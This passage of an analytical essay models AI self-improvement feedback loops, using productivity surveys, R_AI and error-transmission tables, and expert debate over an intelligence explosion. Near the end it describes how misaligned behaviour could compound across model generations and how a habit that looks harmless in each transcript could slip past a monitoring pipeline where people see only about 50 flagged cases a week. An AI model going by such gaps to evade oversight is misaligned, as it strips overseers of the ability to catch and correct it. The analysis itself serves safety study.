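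METR also learned that employees who used the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5. This doubling would meet the economists' threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead on the index. But the answers came from informal polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

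The study has other limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in general ability. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

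### The argument over an intelligence explosion

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The economists' figures imply only about 1.8 times. The choice of productivity figure could explain part of this difference. Technical workers in an earlier METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Using that range instead of Anthropic's fourfold estimate in the economists' formula raises the required strength to about 4 to 7 times the current level.

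Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and he expects diminishing returns to make each further speed-up take more resources. He also saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September, though METR's study has weakened that point, at least for Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Burtsev's terms, they find that σ is positive, which lowers R_AI, but not necessarily to below 1.

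Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement". If "lossy" means that part of each gain is lost on the way to the next model, it describes a χ below 1. Such losses are a good reason to expect less growth than the research gain alone would suggest, but they don't rule out a takeoff. In Burtsev's rapid scenario, half of each gain is lost at the start, and R_AI is still 3.75.

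The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a much stronger feedback loop. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly once they could practise on problems with checkable answers. His argument is stronger for work such as making a training program run faster than for choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

The companies expect more automation. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic thinks it is likely heading for a period in which AI does much of the development while people set directions and judge results. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. These statements show what the people with the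 most information expect, but they don't measure R_AI.

### How errors change the surviving share

Errors affect capability growth mainly through χ, because an improvement has to be real and pass testing before it can help build the next model. Suppose AI agents propose 100 changes to a training method. Twenty are good and would each add one unit of progress if developers adopted them. The other 80 would each subtract a quarter of a unit. A grader decides which changes to adopt, and a/σ is 1.3.

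| Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | f/t | Net progress | χ | R_AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.06 | 17 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.02 | 9.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

From the first row to the second, a better grader lowers f/t, and with it the error gain, and raises R_AI above 1. In the third row, a stricter grader lowers f/t again but also rejects half of the good changes. This row has the lowest chance of errors spreading and the weakest capability growth.

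Because χ can't exceed 1, R_AI can never be higher than a/σ. In Burtsev's smooth scaling scenario, a/σ is 0.25 at the start and falls from there, so a pipeline without a single error would still be subcritical. In the weak supercritical scenario, a/σ starts at 1.5, and perfect transmission would take R_AI above 1 immediately. Reducing errors can therefore tip the balance only if research would be productive enough without them. (Errors can also lower a, since a model with flawed habits is a worse researcher.)

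χ depends on the number of errors, which a low gain doesn't determine by itself. In the earlier pipeline with a gain of 0.6 and an error floor of 5%, five times as many new errors per generation would raise the floor to 25%. The pipeline would still be subcritical for errors, but it would lose far more of its research gains.

Code review affects both χ and the error gain. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which lowers χ because finished work has to wait. Claude now also reviews proposed changes. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, which human engineers had missed. But if Claude replaced human reviewers and missed the same kinds of mistake in review that it makes when writing code, both χ and the error gain would rise.

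### Four combinations

With a low error gain and a low R_AI, errors shrink, but improvement eventually stops. Anthropic's test of how much models can speed up a small training program shows how this could happen. The optimised program must pass fixed correctness checks, which limits the errors that get through. Claude models' average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, but each speed-up leaves less to gain. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can only double.

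A high error gain with a low R_AI is the worst case for a developer. In the majority-vote training run that collapsed, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost every problem. Nobody measured R_AI in that run, but such a model can't contribute much to research.

Patel's forecast would combine a low error gain with a high R_AI. AI systems would propose changes and test them in experiments, and only real improvements would reach the next model. No public evidence shows a company in this state. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that this could work for every kind of task. It argues that models need practice to get good at most things, that the data for this practice often don't exist, and that automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. A grader that can't recognise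 success has an f/t close to 1, so it would neither stop errors nor pick out the changes that help. A low error gain with a high R_AI therefore looks most plausible for narrow, checkable skills.

In the remaining case, capability growth feeds on itself while some class of errors multiplies. Suppose R_AI would be 1.1 without a certain class of errors. The class affects 0.1% of research output at first, has a gain of 1.2, and lowers R_AI by 1% for every percentage point of output it affects. R_AI falls below 1 once the class reaches about 9%, which takes 25 generations. Even with a gain of 2, it takes seven generations. Until then, both improvements and errors grow.

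A type of error that doesn't interfere with research could spread for even longer, because it would never slow the loop down. Wrong dates for small bridges are a harmless example. Anthropic describes a dangerous one, in which the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models compounds, becoming more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Anthropic also thinks that capable, well-aligned models might instead find new ways to solve the problem.

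Faster research could make such a class of errors harder to find. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. That may be a sensible way to catch severe incidents, but those 50 would probably not include a habit that looks harmless in each transcript, even if it became more common with each new model.
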